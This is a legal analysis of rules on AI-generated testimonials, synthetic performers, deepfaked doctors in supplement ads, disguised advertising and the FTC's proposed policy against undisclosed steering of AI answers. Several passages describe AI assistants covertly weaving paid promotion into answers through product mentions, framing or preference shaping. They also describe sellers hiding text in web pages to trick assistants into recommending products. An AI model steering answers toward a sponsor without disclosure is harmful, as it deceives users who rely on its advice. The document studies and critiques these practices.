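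The Rule's definition of someone who gives a testimonial uses the word "individual", by which the FTC means a single human being. A synthetic performer can still fall within the definition because it includes anyone "purportedly" giving a testimonial, and a ban on pretending that a person exists would be pointless if it applied only to real people. The word "individual" does exclude organisations, so an invented medical institute that recommends a vitamin falls outside the ban on fake testimonials, although its recommendation is still deceptive under Section 5.

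The equivalent ban in Europe is simpler to apply. Since 2022, the UCPD's list of practices that are always unfair has included submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements, so nobody has to show that the average consumer would have chosen differently.

### Four test scripts

Small changes to a script can determine whether an ad is lawful. Suppose a company wants a generated video to advertise its diet shake.

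A synthetic performer in an ad for a diet shake might say "I lost twenty pounds". She does not exist, never drank the shake and lost no weight, so the line misrepresents everything the Rule covers. The company also needs evidence that the shake works and that twenty pounds is a normal result, because the FTC assumes that viewers take a customer's experience with a key feature of a product as typical. If users generally lose five pounds, the company has to disclose that in the ad. A "Results not typical" notice is unlikely to be enough, because when the FTC tested that notice and a longer one, neither adequately reduced the impression that the results were representative.

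Even if the company labelled the performer as AI-generated, viewers could still believe the story, as they may when an ad discloses that actors are playing customers. The FTC said that such disclosed actors fall outside the Rule "unless the underlying testimonials were fake or false". On that approach, the company needs a real customer who lost twenty pounds and reported it. If the label also stated that no such customer exists, the ad would still convey that the shake causes weight loss, and the company would still need proof of that.

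If the performer says only "It's $29.99 a month, and you can cancel any time", she is not endorsing the product, just as the painkiller announcer was not, but the price and terms must be accurate. If the video looks like something a customer filmed in her car, and she sips the shake and smiles, her apparent enjoyment may be a recommendation, as the student's was. If she instead says "I pay $29.99 a month", she is claiming to subscribe, and a language model asked for ten livelier versions of the original line could easily produce that wording.

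The company might instead have a language model summarise 600 genuine reviews, so that the performer says "Customers tell us it keeps them full until lunch". This makes the customers endorsers, though the performer is still an announcer. The FTC lets advertisers reword an endorsement if they don't distort it, and it treats the results of a customer poll as a claim about what buyers can typically expect. If 200 of the 600 reviewers complained that they were hungry by 10 a.m., the line is misleading. If the model adds a detail that appears in none of the reviews, such as a customer who came off her blood-pressure pills, the company has created a false testimonial. If the script merges the reviewers into one woman who says "I", that woman is an invented person even though every remark is genuine.

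The hosting exception would not cover such a summary, because it applies only to displaying reviews that consumers submitted. Amazon proposed a broader definition that included moderating reviews, organising them and combining them into star ratings, but the FTC rejected it because these activities go beyond hosting. Even an accurate summary would not prove that the shake suppresses appetite, because the FTC does not accept customers' endorsements as scientific evidence.

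The most difficult case involves a real customer. Suppose Maria drank the shake, lost twenty pounds and signed a form allowing the company to generate videos of her, and in one video her digital replica speaks words she never said. Her consent settles whether the company may use her face and voice, but not whether the ad is honest. California's two digital-replica statutes, in force since January 2025, deal with the first question, according to Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass' *AI, Influencers, and Liability* (2026).

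Whether a generated replica of Maria, a real customer, can legitimately endorse a product depends on whether she holds the view it expresses. Actors and celebrities read scripts that others wrote, and their endorsements are legitimate if they mean what they say. If Maria reads the script and agrees with it, the generated version should also be acceptable, including a faithful translation into a language she doesn't speak. If the script falsely says she lost thirty-five pounds, the ad misrepresents her experience. Lines that she would probably have agreed with but has never seen fall between these cases. The FTC allows paraphrase unless the ad represents that it is giving the endorser's exact words, for example by using quotation marks. Footage of Maria speaking the words arguably makes that representation more strongly than quotation marks do. The safest course is to have her approve each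 line, though this would be tedious for 4,000 variants.

A company can also keep using a person's replica to endorse a product after that person has stopped using it. Under the Guides, the company may keep running the ad only while it has good reason to believe that Maria still uses the shake. If the endorser is an expert or a celebrity, the company must also have good reason to believe that they still hold the views in the ad. In the FTC's example, a paint manufacturer that changes its formula must ask the building contractor who endorsed the old paint whether he would endorse the new one.

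The company also may not improve Maria's looks in any way that bears on the product. In another of the FTC's examples, an advertiser illustrates a truthful testimonial from someone who went from 300 pounds to 250 with a picture of a person who appears to weigh about 100. The picture suggests that the endorser lost about 200 pounds instead of 50. A replica with a slightly slimmer face than Maria's would exaggerate the shake's effect in the same way.

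Medvi, an American telehealth company, altered pictures much more drastically. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes a New York Times article reporting that Medvi's first website showed smiling models who looked AI-generated and before-and-after weight-loss photographs from around the web with the faces changed. The weight loss in such pictures may be real, but unless the people in them were Medvi's patients, the site was showing customers who did not exist. The site also had a scrolling row of media logos that made it look as if Bloomberg and the Times had covered the company, when it had only advertised there. The FTC can treat an organisation's name as an endorsement, but the Rule's ban on fake testimonials covers only individuals, so the agency would have to rely on Section 5 to challenge the logos.

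### Generated doctors

A New York Times investigation published on 21 July 2026 found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans on social media, apparently aimed at older women, according to the newspaper's summary in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. Kaur, in *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You*, describes AI-generated influencers who show off how they look after 50 or 77 days of eating beetroot. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* adds that the doctors often display fabricated credentials, and that some ads falsely claim that supplements work better than prescription drugs.

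A generated doctor cannot meet the Guides' requirements for an expert endorser, because he has no qualifications and has examined nothing. Those requirements also apply when an ad only implies expertise, and a white coat usually implies it. In the FTC's examples, a real physician who promises that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by fifty points, on the strength of letters from satisfied customers or a study of rodents, is personally liable along with the advertiser. That liability gives a real doctor a reason to check the evidence before endorsing a drug, a safeguard that is missing when the doctor is generated.

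A small "AI-generated" tag would have to be clear to the people the ad targets. The FTC gives the example of a television ad for an app that supposedly halts cognitive decline, in which older actors play satisfied users. The agency would judge whether the notice that they are actors is clear from the viewpoint of older viewers, including those whose sight, hearing or thinking has declined.

These ads predate the Times's reporting. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) traces reports back to March 2025, when Rolling Stone described such videos selling unproven supplements. CBS News reported on deepfaked doctors that August, and the accounts were still thriving in 2026. Real influencers are also unreliable about supplements. In a study of German Instagram posts described by Nutritional Outlook (2026), none of the influencers warned about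 overdoses or mentioned interactions with other drugs. Generative AI has made it cheaper to produce a spokesperson with apparent medical authority, in a market where the health claims were already poor.

Some sellers use the faces of real experts instead. Full Fact's *Revealed* found deepfaked academics on TikTok and Instagram promoting supplements, with links to an American company called Wellness Nest. The French newspaper 20 Minutes had reported similar deepfakes of prominent French people, with links to the same company. The investor Mark Cuban told the FTC during its rulemaking that he had received more than 100 emails from people who bought fake products because of ads misusing his image and those of his *Shark Tank* co-stars.

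### Humann v. Ambrosia

Ambrosia Brands, which owns Rosabella, one of the brands in the Times investigation, was already being sued. Humann, which sells a beetroot supplement called SuperBeets, filed the suit in February 2026. According to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed or influenced the making of hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads that oversold its products, and that all or nearly all of the "doctors" in the posts were AI-generated. The people who made the videos earned a commission on each sale, and Humann says Ambrosia coached them in a private channel on the chat service Discord.

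404 Media also reports that one of these creators, a New Zealander, made a Rosabella video that got 1.3 million views. He copied the script from another account and changed it to present the supplement as a long-standing remedy from Africa or Asia. He generated two Black women, one of them a speaker on a stage, and picked a voice from his own list, which included names such as "Sad Black Woman in Car". In another video, he said his performers often look old because older people seem wiser and buyers relate to someone their own age. To sell health products to a 50-year-old, he advised, "make your avatar 50 years old".

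Remarks like these could be valuable evidence because intent helps show that an implied claim is material. The maker of the ads said on camera that he designed the speakers to be believed, but Humann still has to connect his intent to Ambrosia.

Ambrosia disputes that connection in its court filings, arguing that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show Ambrosia induced the videos or materially contributed to them. This argument does not depend on the doctors being real. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it used no AI-generated accounts and that its popularity came from real customers and creators. But 404 Media found job listings on Rosabella's LinkedIn page for editors who would each produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts, and a video in which the brand's founder gave the New Zealand creator a Rolex.

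The case was still pending when 404 Media reported on it. Humann's claim of injury looks vulnerable. It argues that Rosabella's false claims undermine public confidence in other beet products, including its own, which is vaguer than showing that customers switched. Temu's suit against Shein gives Humann some support on responsibility. Tushnet (2026) reports that the court in that case accepted that a company can be liable for false posts it instructed paid influencers to make.

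The Consumer Review Rule would fit these facts better than a competitor's lawsuit does. A company that causes the spread of testimonials about its own products is liable if it should have known they were fake. If Humann can prove that the company coached people to make them, that would be strong evidence of knowledge. The exception for general invitations would not apply, because it covers asking purchasers about their own experiences, and these creators were writing lines for characters. But only the government can enforce the Rule, so Humann cannot use it.

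### Warning letters under the Rule

The FTC's early use of the Rule has concerned more traditional fakery. On 22 December 2025 its staff sent warning letters to ten companies. The template, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), tells each company that staff have reason to believe it broke the Rule, demands a reply within five business days, and mentions civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It does not mention AI. In its sample violation, a company pays employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtains reviews from people who have no experience of its products. The letter's summary of the Rule covers reviewers who misstate their use or experience of a product, but only the attached text of the Rule mentions reviewers who do not exist.

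The FTC could bring a case under the Rule over a generated testimonial without proving that AI made the video. Before filing a complaint, it could require the company to name the customer who supposedly lost twenty pounds, or the doctor and his medical school. A company that used a real person should be able to answer quickly.

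## Whether people can tell that they are looking at an advertisement

An ad can deceive people about where it comes from even when every claim in it is true and everyone in it is real. Suppose a news site runs an article called "Five Reasons You Wake at 3 a.m.", and the fifth reason is an old mattress. A mattress company wrote the article and paid the site to run it. The facts about sleep may be right and the mattress excellent, but readers think a journalist with nothing to sell picked those facts. They therefore trust the article more than they would trust a brochure, and some would not have opened it if they had known who wrote it.

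A *source disclosure* tells people that a message is an ad or that someone paid the speaker, while an *origin label* tells them that AI generated a person, image or recording. If the mattress article carried only the words "written with AI", readers would still take it for journalism.

### The rules on disguised ads

In its December 2015 Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements, the FTC said that an ad violates Section 5 if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source in a way that matters to them, even if its claims about the product are true. The FTC drew this principle from older decisions, including cases against salespeople who got into people's homes by pretending to conduct a survey. The pretense was deceptive even if the salespeople were honest once inside. Similarly, if a headline on a news site looks like a story but leads to an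 ad, a label on the page that opens comes too late to prevent the deception.

The FTC considers the disguise material because people who mistake an ad for independent content are likely to believe its claims more readily, or to spend time on something they would have skipped. An obvious ad, such as a banner showing a shoe and its price, doesn't need a label. The more an ad resembles the content around it, in looks and in subject, the more it needs one. In a guide for businesses that accompanied the statement, the agency recommends plain words such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement" and warns against "Promoted", which could suggest that the site endorses the content.

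In 2016 the FTC brought a case against the department store Lord & Taylor, which had paid the online magazine Nylon to run an article about its new clothing line. The store had also given 50 fashion influencers a paisley dress each and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 apiece to post pictures of themselves wearing it. The dress sold out. The FTC alleged that readers and followers did not know the store was paying, not that anyone had misdescribed the dress. Lord & Taylor settled.

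The EU's UCPD is stricter. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. In 2021, in a dispute between two German clothing retailers both called Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that payment need not be money. Letting a magazine use photographs for free can be enough, if there is a definite link between that benefit and the promotion. Since 2022 the list has also included showing search results without disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking.

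### Labels that readers miss

These rules help only if readers see the label and understand it. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested both in *Going Native* (2016). They showed 242 adults an ad written as a news article, a format known as *native advertising*. Each person saw one of 12 versions, with a label at the top, middle or bottom that read "Advertising", "Sponsored Content", "Brand Voice" or "Presented by" with the sponsor's name. Seventeen people, about 7%, recognised the article as an ad. People were more likely to recognise it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom. In a second experiment, 60 people read the article while a device tracked their eyes. About 90% looked at a label in the middle, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top.

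The eye-tracking result is a problem for the FTC's guide, which recommends placing the label in front of or above the headline so that readers know what they are reading before they start. People's eyes go to the headline and then down into the text, so they can skip a label above it. A careful publisher would put labels both above and below the headline. The results on wording are less certain, because only 17 people recognized the ad across 12 versions, or one or two per version.

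Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later ran a similar experiment online with 738 American adults. Again, fewer than one in ten recognised the ad, although better-designed labels helped. Those who did recognise it thought less of the publisher. This supports the FTC's view that the disguise is material, because readers react differently when they know they are looking at an ad. It also means that effective labels can harm a publisher's reputation.

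FTC staff reached a slightly more hopeful result in *Blurred Lines* (2017), which reports an experiment with 48 people who looked at search results and native ads on computers and phones. Some saw the original labels and others saw labels that staff had changed to follow the agency's advice. The changed labels made people more likely to recognise the ads, though many still missed some of them. The sample was small, so the study gives only a rough estimate of the size of the improvement.

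All these experiments took place in artificial conditions, and some people may have seen a label and forgotten it by the time the researchers asked. But in the two larger experiments the ad misled more than nine in ten participants, far more than the significant minority the law requires to show deception. An advertiser therefore cannot assume that adding a label is enough to protect it. To win a contested case, the FTC would still do best to test the ad in question.

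On real websites, the labels can be worse than in the laboratory. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied *advertorials*, ads written to look like articles. They visited 450 news sites from one American and two European locations, and over five months collected 186,000 web addresses that the ads led to. They looked for cases in which a reader clicks on what looks like another story and lands on an outside page that imitates journalism and sells something, such as a pillow or a security camera.

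One study found more than 10,000 cases of advertorials. About one news site in three carried ads that led to them, including CNN, Euronews and The Guardian, and 44% of the advertorials dealt with sensitive topics such as health products. The pages had disclaimers, but these were hard to notice because they were small, faint and out of the way, and their wording was harder to understand than the surrounding text. Users in the United States met 2.5 times as many different advertorial sites as users in the EU. Stricter European law could explain the difference, as could advertisers' greater interest in American customers.

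Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted a page only if it was built like an advertorial and its web domain also looked suspicious to security services. Because these criteria select for bad actors, their findings about disclaimers may not hold for a well-known brand's sponsored article in a newspaper. Their result is strong evidence that reputable sites send readers to disguised ads, the situation the FTC's survey-taker cases anticipated. Anyone can now use a language model to write such a page, including invented reader comments, in a few minutes.

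### Promotion inside an AI answer

An advertorial is a distinct article, so a suspicious reader can look for a label at the top of the page or check who owns the site. But an AI assistant writes a new answer for each question, and a promotion can be part of the answer itself.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish several ways to do this. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she sleeps badly and asks for advice. The assistant could answer as it normally would and show a labelled ad for a mattress underneath. That is the separate ad block familiar from search engines. Or it could do one of the following:

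- *Product mention.* The answer itself recommends a particular mattress, because its maker has paid.
- *Framing.* The answer names no brand but spends two paragraphs on worn-out mattresses and one line on coffee.
- *Redirection.* The assistant steers her towards an action, for example by offering to book a visit to a showroom.
- *Preference shaping.* Over months of conversation, the assistant leads her to think of sleep as something to buy.

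Each of these is harder to notice than the one before. A label can go beside a brand name, but framing leaves nothing to attach a label to, and every sentence in the answer might be true. The same methods work outside text. A company could pay to have a coding assistant choose its service whenever a programmer asks for a certain kind of program, and the programmer's employer would then pay for that service every month.

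To measure influence of this kind, Qiu and Mei compare what the assistant does with what it would have done otherwise. For a given user and question, let $p_0$ be the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or the user selects it, when nobody intervenes. Let $p_1$ be the same probability when somebody does intervene, for example by paying for an instruction to favour the product. Then

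$$\text{influence} = p_1 - p_0.$$

If an assistant would name a certain mattress in 5 answers out of 100 without a deal and in 40 with one, the deal's influence is 35 percentage points. Nobody could discover this from a single answer, because the assistant might have named that mattress anyway and the user has no answers given without the deal for comparison.

Some of the auctions researchers have proposed would make labelling even harder. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) divides the proposed auctions into two groups. In the first, advertisers bid for a place in the answer, such as a paragraph, which keeps the ad at least partly separate. In the second, they bid to change the probabilities from which the model picks each word. A simple version would average the probabilities the bidders want, weighted by their bids. If one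 hotel chain bids three cents and wants its own name as the next word with a probability of 80%, and a rival bids one cent and gives that name no chance, the name comes up with a probability of $(3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0)/4 = 0.6$. Advertisers would then have influenced every word a little, so an honest label would have to cover the whole answer.

### What the assistants do now

Companies have so far been more cautious than the researchers. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' own documents as of May 2026 and found no company that described selling ads within the text of its assistant's answers.

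| Assistant | Paid ads | What the company says about them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, for eligible users of the Free and Go plans | Ads appear below the answer, labelled and visually separate, and do not influence it |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Ads appear below the answer, after a line in an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Yes | Ads from existing campaigns can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
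| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | It helps users shop, and Meta may use their chats to choose the ads they see on its other services |
| Perplexity | No | It shows product cards, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | It will stay free of ads and of unsolicited product placements, and advertisers will not influence answers |

An ad shown separately from the answer can still draw on everything the user has typed. Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to choose an ad for Copilot. OpenAI runs an auction that weighs an advertiser's bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation, and it may also use past chats to personalise ads. A user who recognises an ad may not realise why it is there. Ads within an AI Overview need the closest watching because they appear closest to the answer's text.

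### Who notices a promotion in an answer

In *GenAI Advertising* (2025), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that wove personalised product ads into its answers, and tested different versions of it on 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, people tended not to click on the notice and instead asked the chatbot to change their ad settings. Qiu and Mei cite several other experiments in which people did not notice woven-in ads and found the answers as helpful as ad-free ones, or more so.

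Someone who recognises a native ad may think less of the publisher, but a hidden promotion in an assistant's answer may look like good service if it is pleasant and specific. This weakens one defence of hidden promotion, that users would leave an assistant whose answers served advertisers, because they cannot leave in protest at something they have not noticed.

Software does better than people on the easier kind of ad. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on a public collection of 30,731 answers from four AI search services (Brave Search, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat). The collection's creators had used language models to insert an ad into 13,996 of the answers. Heineking's team then tried to evade the detectors by changing the model that wrote the test ads and by rewriting the ads in different styles, from open praise to a passing mention among several alternatives, and from lists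 of features to appeals to emotion. Detectors trained to locate the exact words of the ad were very effective and remained largely reliable under these changes. Lightweight detectors, which could run on an ordinary phone or laptop, were much easier to evade.

Researchers inserted all the ads in that test, and each ad promoted a particular item. They can be detected by looking for a named product and the language around it. An answer that merely dwells on mattresses instead of coffee contains no such clue. To detect this kind of framing, someone would have to run the same question many times with and without the paid instruction, which in practice only the assistant's owner can do.

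### The FTC's proposed policy on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some undisclosed changes to AI systems as deceptive. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, six days later. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies market AI systems as tools that aim to give the best output they can within technical limits.
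2. Users therefore expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it, which usually include accuracy.
3. If a company deliberately steers the system towards a different objective without telling them, its marketing has misled them.
4. The difference matters, because people rely on the answers.

The key sentence of the FTC's proposed policy statement, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), covers companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users have chosen or would reasonably expect. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices and does not treat a false answer as a violation in itself. A system also does not have to pursue accuracy alone. IAPP's *Consumers deserve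 the truth about AI systems* quotes the FTC's acknowledgement that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity and clarity, and may even ask for something inaccurate for fun.

To avoid liability through disclosure, a company would have to tell users clearly that its system puts some other objective first. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a notice that appears once and is afterwards found only in small print. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. This standard is sensible because many readers overlook a label on a single article, but the FTC gives little guidance on what would meet it.

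The FTC's statement was still a proposal in mid-August 2026, two weeks after the deadline for comments. Even if finalized, it would not bind courts or companies. It would only set out how the FTC interprets Section 5, including its contested view that the section overrides some state AI laws, and how the agency plans to use the section.

### Whether the policy covers paid recommendations

The proposal's wording does cover paid recommendations by AI assistants. A person who asks which mattress to buy wants the one that suits her, and an assistant that names the highest bidder's mattress is pursuing a different objective. The FTC also says that the company's motive, including profit, is irrelevant. But advertising did not prompt the proposal. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) described only "undisclosed ideological objectives", and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments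 on the use of AI "for ideological ends".

That focus explains most of the criticism. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that an AI company's answers are mostly non-commercial speech, which the government may not correct for bias. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. Encyclopaedias have also promised accuracy and impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles. Yet they accept that a product recommendation based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. The FTC has long said the same about search engines that do not mark their paid results.

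Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compare the policy to requiring a disclaimer from any newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideology above accuracy. That requirement would plainly be unconstitutional. But if the newspaper had taken money for an article and hidden the payment, the FTC could act under its existing rules on disguised ads, as it did over Nylon's article for Lord & Taylor. The groups also object that the policy would make companies confess their own values, while the Constitution generally allows the government to require only factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. A notice that a mattress maker paid for a recommendation is a disclosure of that kind.

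The objections about evidence are harder to dismiss. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that motive is irrelevant but argues that the FTC has assumed the promise on which its case depends. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery and objects that the FTC offers no copy test to show that users take a more specific promise from them. The FTC relies on a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows only reliance, and that people could rely just as heavily on a system that they expect to balance several objectives. The civil-liberties groups similarly complain that the FTC requires advertisers to substantiate their claims yet cites no survey of what users expect.

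The gap in evidence is smaller for paid recommendations, because people have learned from search engines to expect a label on paid results. The gap may grow as assistants carry more ads, since some users may come to assume that a free assistant's recommendations are for sale. The FTC would need to survey users to find out whether they do. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that AI companies already warn users in their terms that answers may be wrong. Those warnings would be a poor defence for an undisclosed paid recommendation, since knowing that an answer may be wrong gives a user no reason to suspect that someone paid for it.

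Sayyed also objects that "accuracy" has no clear meaning when someone asks for advice, because many answers can be reasonable. That is true of advice about mattresses, but the FTC could bring a case about payment without deciding which mattress is best. It would need to prove, from contracts and instructions, that the company took money to favour one and did not say so. Sayyed suggests that the FTC should confine itself to facts it can verify, which would still allow it to act against paid steering.

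The proposal could add to the older rules in cases where nobody has bought an ad. Qiu and Mei point out that a platform can favour its own products without taking outside money. Its assistant might then have no sponsor to disclose, but would still be pursuing an objective that users do not expect. The FTC's theory covers that case more naturally than a rule about disguised ads does. The theory fits badly when an outside seller hides text in a web page to trick the assistant into recommending its product, because the assistant's owner has not chosen to steer anything. The seller would be the obvious target for enforcement in that case.

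The civil-liberties groups would rather have companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation begins. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publication would expose a crude deal, such as an instruction always to mention one brand, but not influence that the company had built in through training or through its choice of which web pages the assistant consults.

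For now, the FTC's simplest case would rest on what the companies have already promised. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic says that advertisers do not influence Claude's. These are express claims, which the FTC presumes to be material. If either were false, the agency would not need a theory of steering or a survey of what people expect from AI.

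## Laws that require a label on AI-generated people and media

New York, California and the European Union now require origin labels on some ads simply because the people or pictures in them are artificial. If a brand pays a blogger to post a video of an AI-generated woman recommending a diet shake, the video may need the origin label "AI-generated person", the source disclosure "Paid partnership", and a disclaimer qualifying the claim about the shake, such as "Most users lose five pounds".

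Under deceptive-practices law, advertisers must disclose a source or add a disclaimer only if viewers would otherwise believe something false that matters to them. New York requires an origin label whenever an ad includes a certain kind of figure, whether or not the ad misleads anyone. An ad showing a generated family eating soup in a generated kitchen therefore needs a label there, even though it probably deceives nobody about the soup.

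### New York's section 396-b

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. It extends section 396-b of the state's General Business Law, which since 1965 has made it a crime for dealers to advertise goods without making clear that they are dealers.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance, and viewers must not be able to recognise it as an identifiable real performer. An AI-written headline or a generated landscape therefore needs no label. Computer graphics made without AI may need one, because the definition is not limited to AI. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic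 Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* interprets the definition as covering digital humans made with conventional visual-effects software, and says digital extras may count as well as lead actors.

The duty falls on anyone who deals in a product or service and "produces or creates" an ad for it. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, takes this to mean the brand. An advertising agency also sells a service, but the ad does not promote that service. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that only carry the ad are exempt. The law's reach beyond New York is unclear because the old part of section 396-b covers ads placed before the public "in this state" and the new part omits those words.

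An advertiser has to disclose a synthetic performer only if it has "actual knowledge" of it. The first draft of the bill also counted what an agent or employee knew, but legislators removed those words, so courts will have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The condition gives brands a reason not to document how their ads were made, because the records would give them the knowledge that triggers the duty, and a brand that asks its agency no questions may avoid having to disclose. Croke Fairchild recommends keeping records anyway, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

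The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the statute does not define a violation. An advertiser that runs 4,000 unlabeled variants of an ad would owe $1,000 if the campaign is a single violation and almost $20 million if every variant counts separately.

The law has three further exemptions:

- *Audio ads.* A radio or podcast ad needs no label. Croke Fairchild cautions against assuming that a generated voice in a video is also exempt.
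- *Translation.* The exemption applies if AI "solely" translates a human performer's speech. Dubbing fits. Software that redraws the performer's mouth to match the new words may not, because it changes the picture too.
- *Expressive works.* A trailer for a film or video game may show a synthetic character without a label if the character's use is consistent with its use in the work itself.

The act names no enforcer and gives consumers no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it. As of the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit over the law and no guidance from the attorney general, who has yet to explain what makes a label "conspicuous".

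### California's SB 1050

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 1050, on 16 September 2026 at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union that sponsored the bill, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). The law applies from January 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Californie / Loi : les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026).

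GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the final text, which adds section 17610 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The section defines a synthetic performer as a figure, voice or representation made at least partly with generative AI that gives a "realistic impression" of a human performance by no identifiable person. The definition excludes conventional computer graphics. The label must be hard to miss and use wording close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted".

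Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, point out that California requires a label only when the performer appears "prominently". The law defines that word broadly, which leaves advertisers a much smaller exemption than the word suggests. A performer is prominent if it demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground, voices the commercial message, or illustrates or reacts to that message. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), a lobbying letter from a coalition of technology and advertising businesses, objected that this goes far beyond the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection is reasonable, since a generated shopper who smiles while the announcer talks is reacting to the message and so counts as prominent. A passer-by in the background probably would not need a label.

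California's law does not have New York's "actual knowledge" condition, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* noted while the bill was pending. A missing label counts as false advertising. Prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a private person who has lost money because of the violation can sue for restitution and an injunction. TechNet's coalition predicted frivolous suits over whether a label was clear enough and asked for 30 days to correct mistakes, which the legislature did not grant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases, but private suits may be more common than that. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely marked "Made in U.S.A." if they would not have bought them otherwise. A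 shopper could make the same argument about an undisclosed synthetic performer, though few people would believe it for a product like soup.

A companion bill, SB 1146, dealt with ads for health products that show AI-generated medical professionals. A committee held it back on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). SB 1050 still covers a generated doctor who depicts no real person, but not a deepfake of a real doctor. Newsom signed a separate bill on real people's likenesses, SB 1111, which adds digital replicas to the state's right-of-publicity law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*.

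California also regulates the makers of AI tools. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to embed hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These duties apply to generators with more than a million monthly users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). Users can leave the visible label off, and an advertiser who does so breaks no rule unless the ad contains a synthetic performer.

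### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

European law places separate duties on the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. A *provider*, which puts a system on the market under its own name, must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. A *deployer*, which uses a system professionally, must tell people, visibly or audibly, that a deep fake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because viewers cannot see it.

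An agency that generates an ad is a deployer, but a brand that commissions the ad without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI is not. The labeling duty for the same video can therefore fall on the agency in Europe and, if Croke Fairchild is right, on the brand in New York. A company outside the EU is also a deployer if it generates a fake celebrity for an ad that runs in the EU.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Commission's guidelines include anyone who "can plausibly exist", reasoning that a realistic invention can deceive people as well as a copy can. On this reading, a synthetic performer who depicts nobody is a deep fake. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice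 may give "existing" its ordinary meaning, which seems to limit the term to fakes of real people, as everyday use does. If it did, the deployer's duty would no longer cover most invented people in ads.

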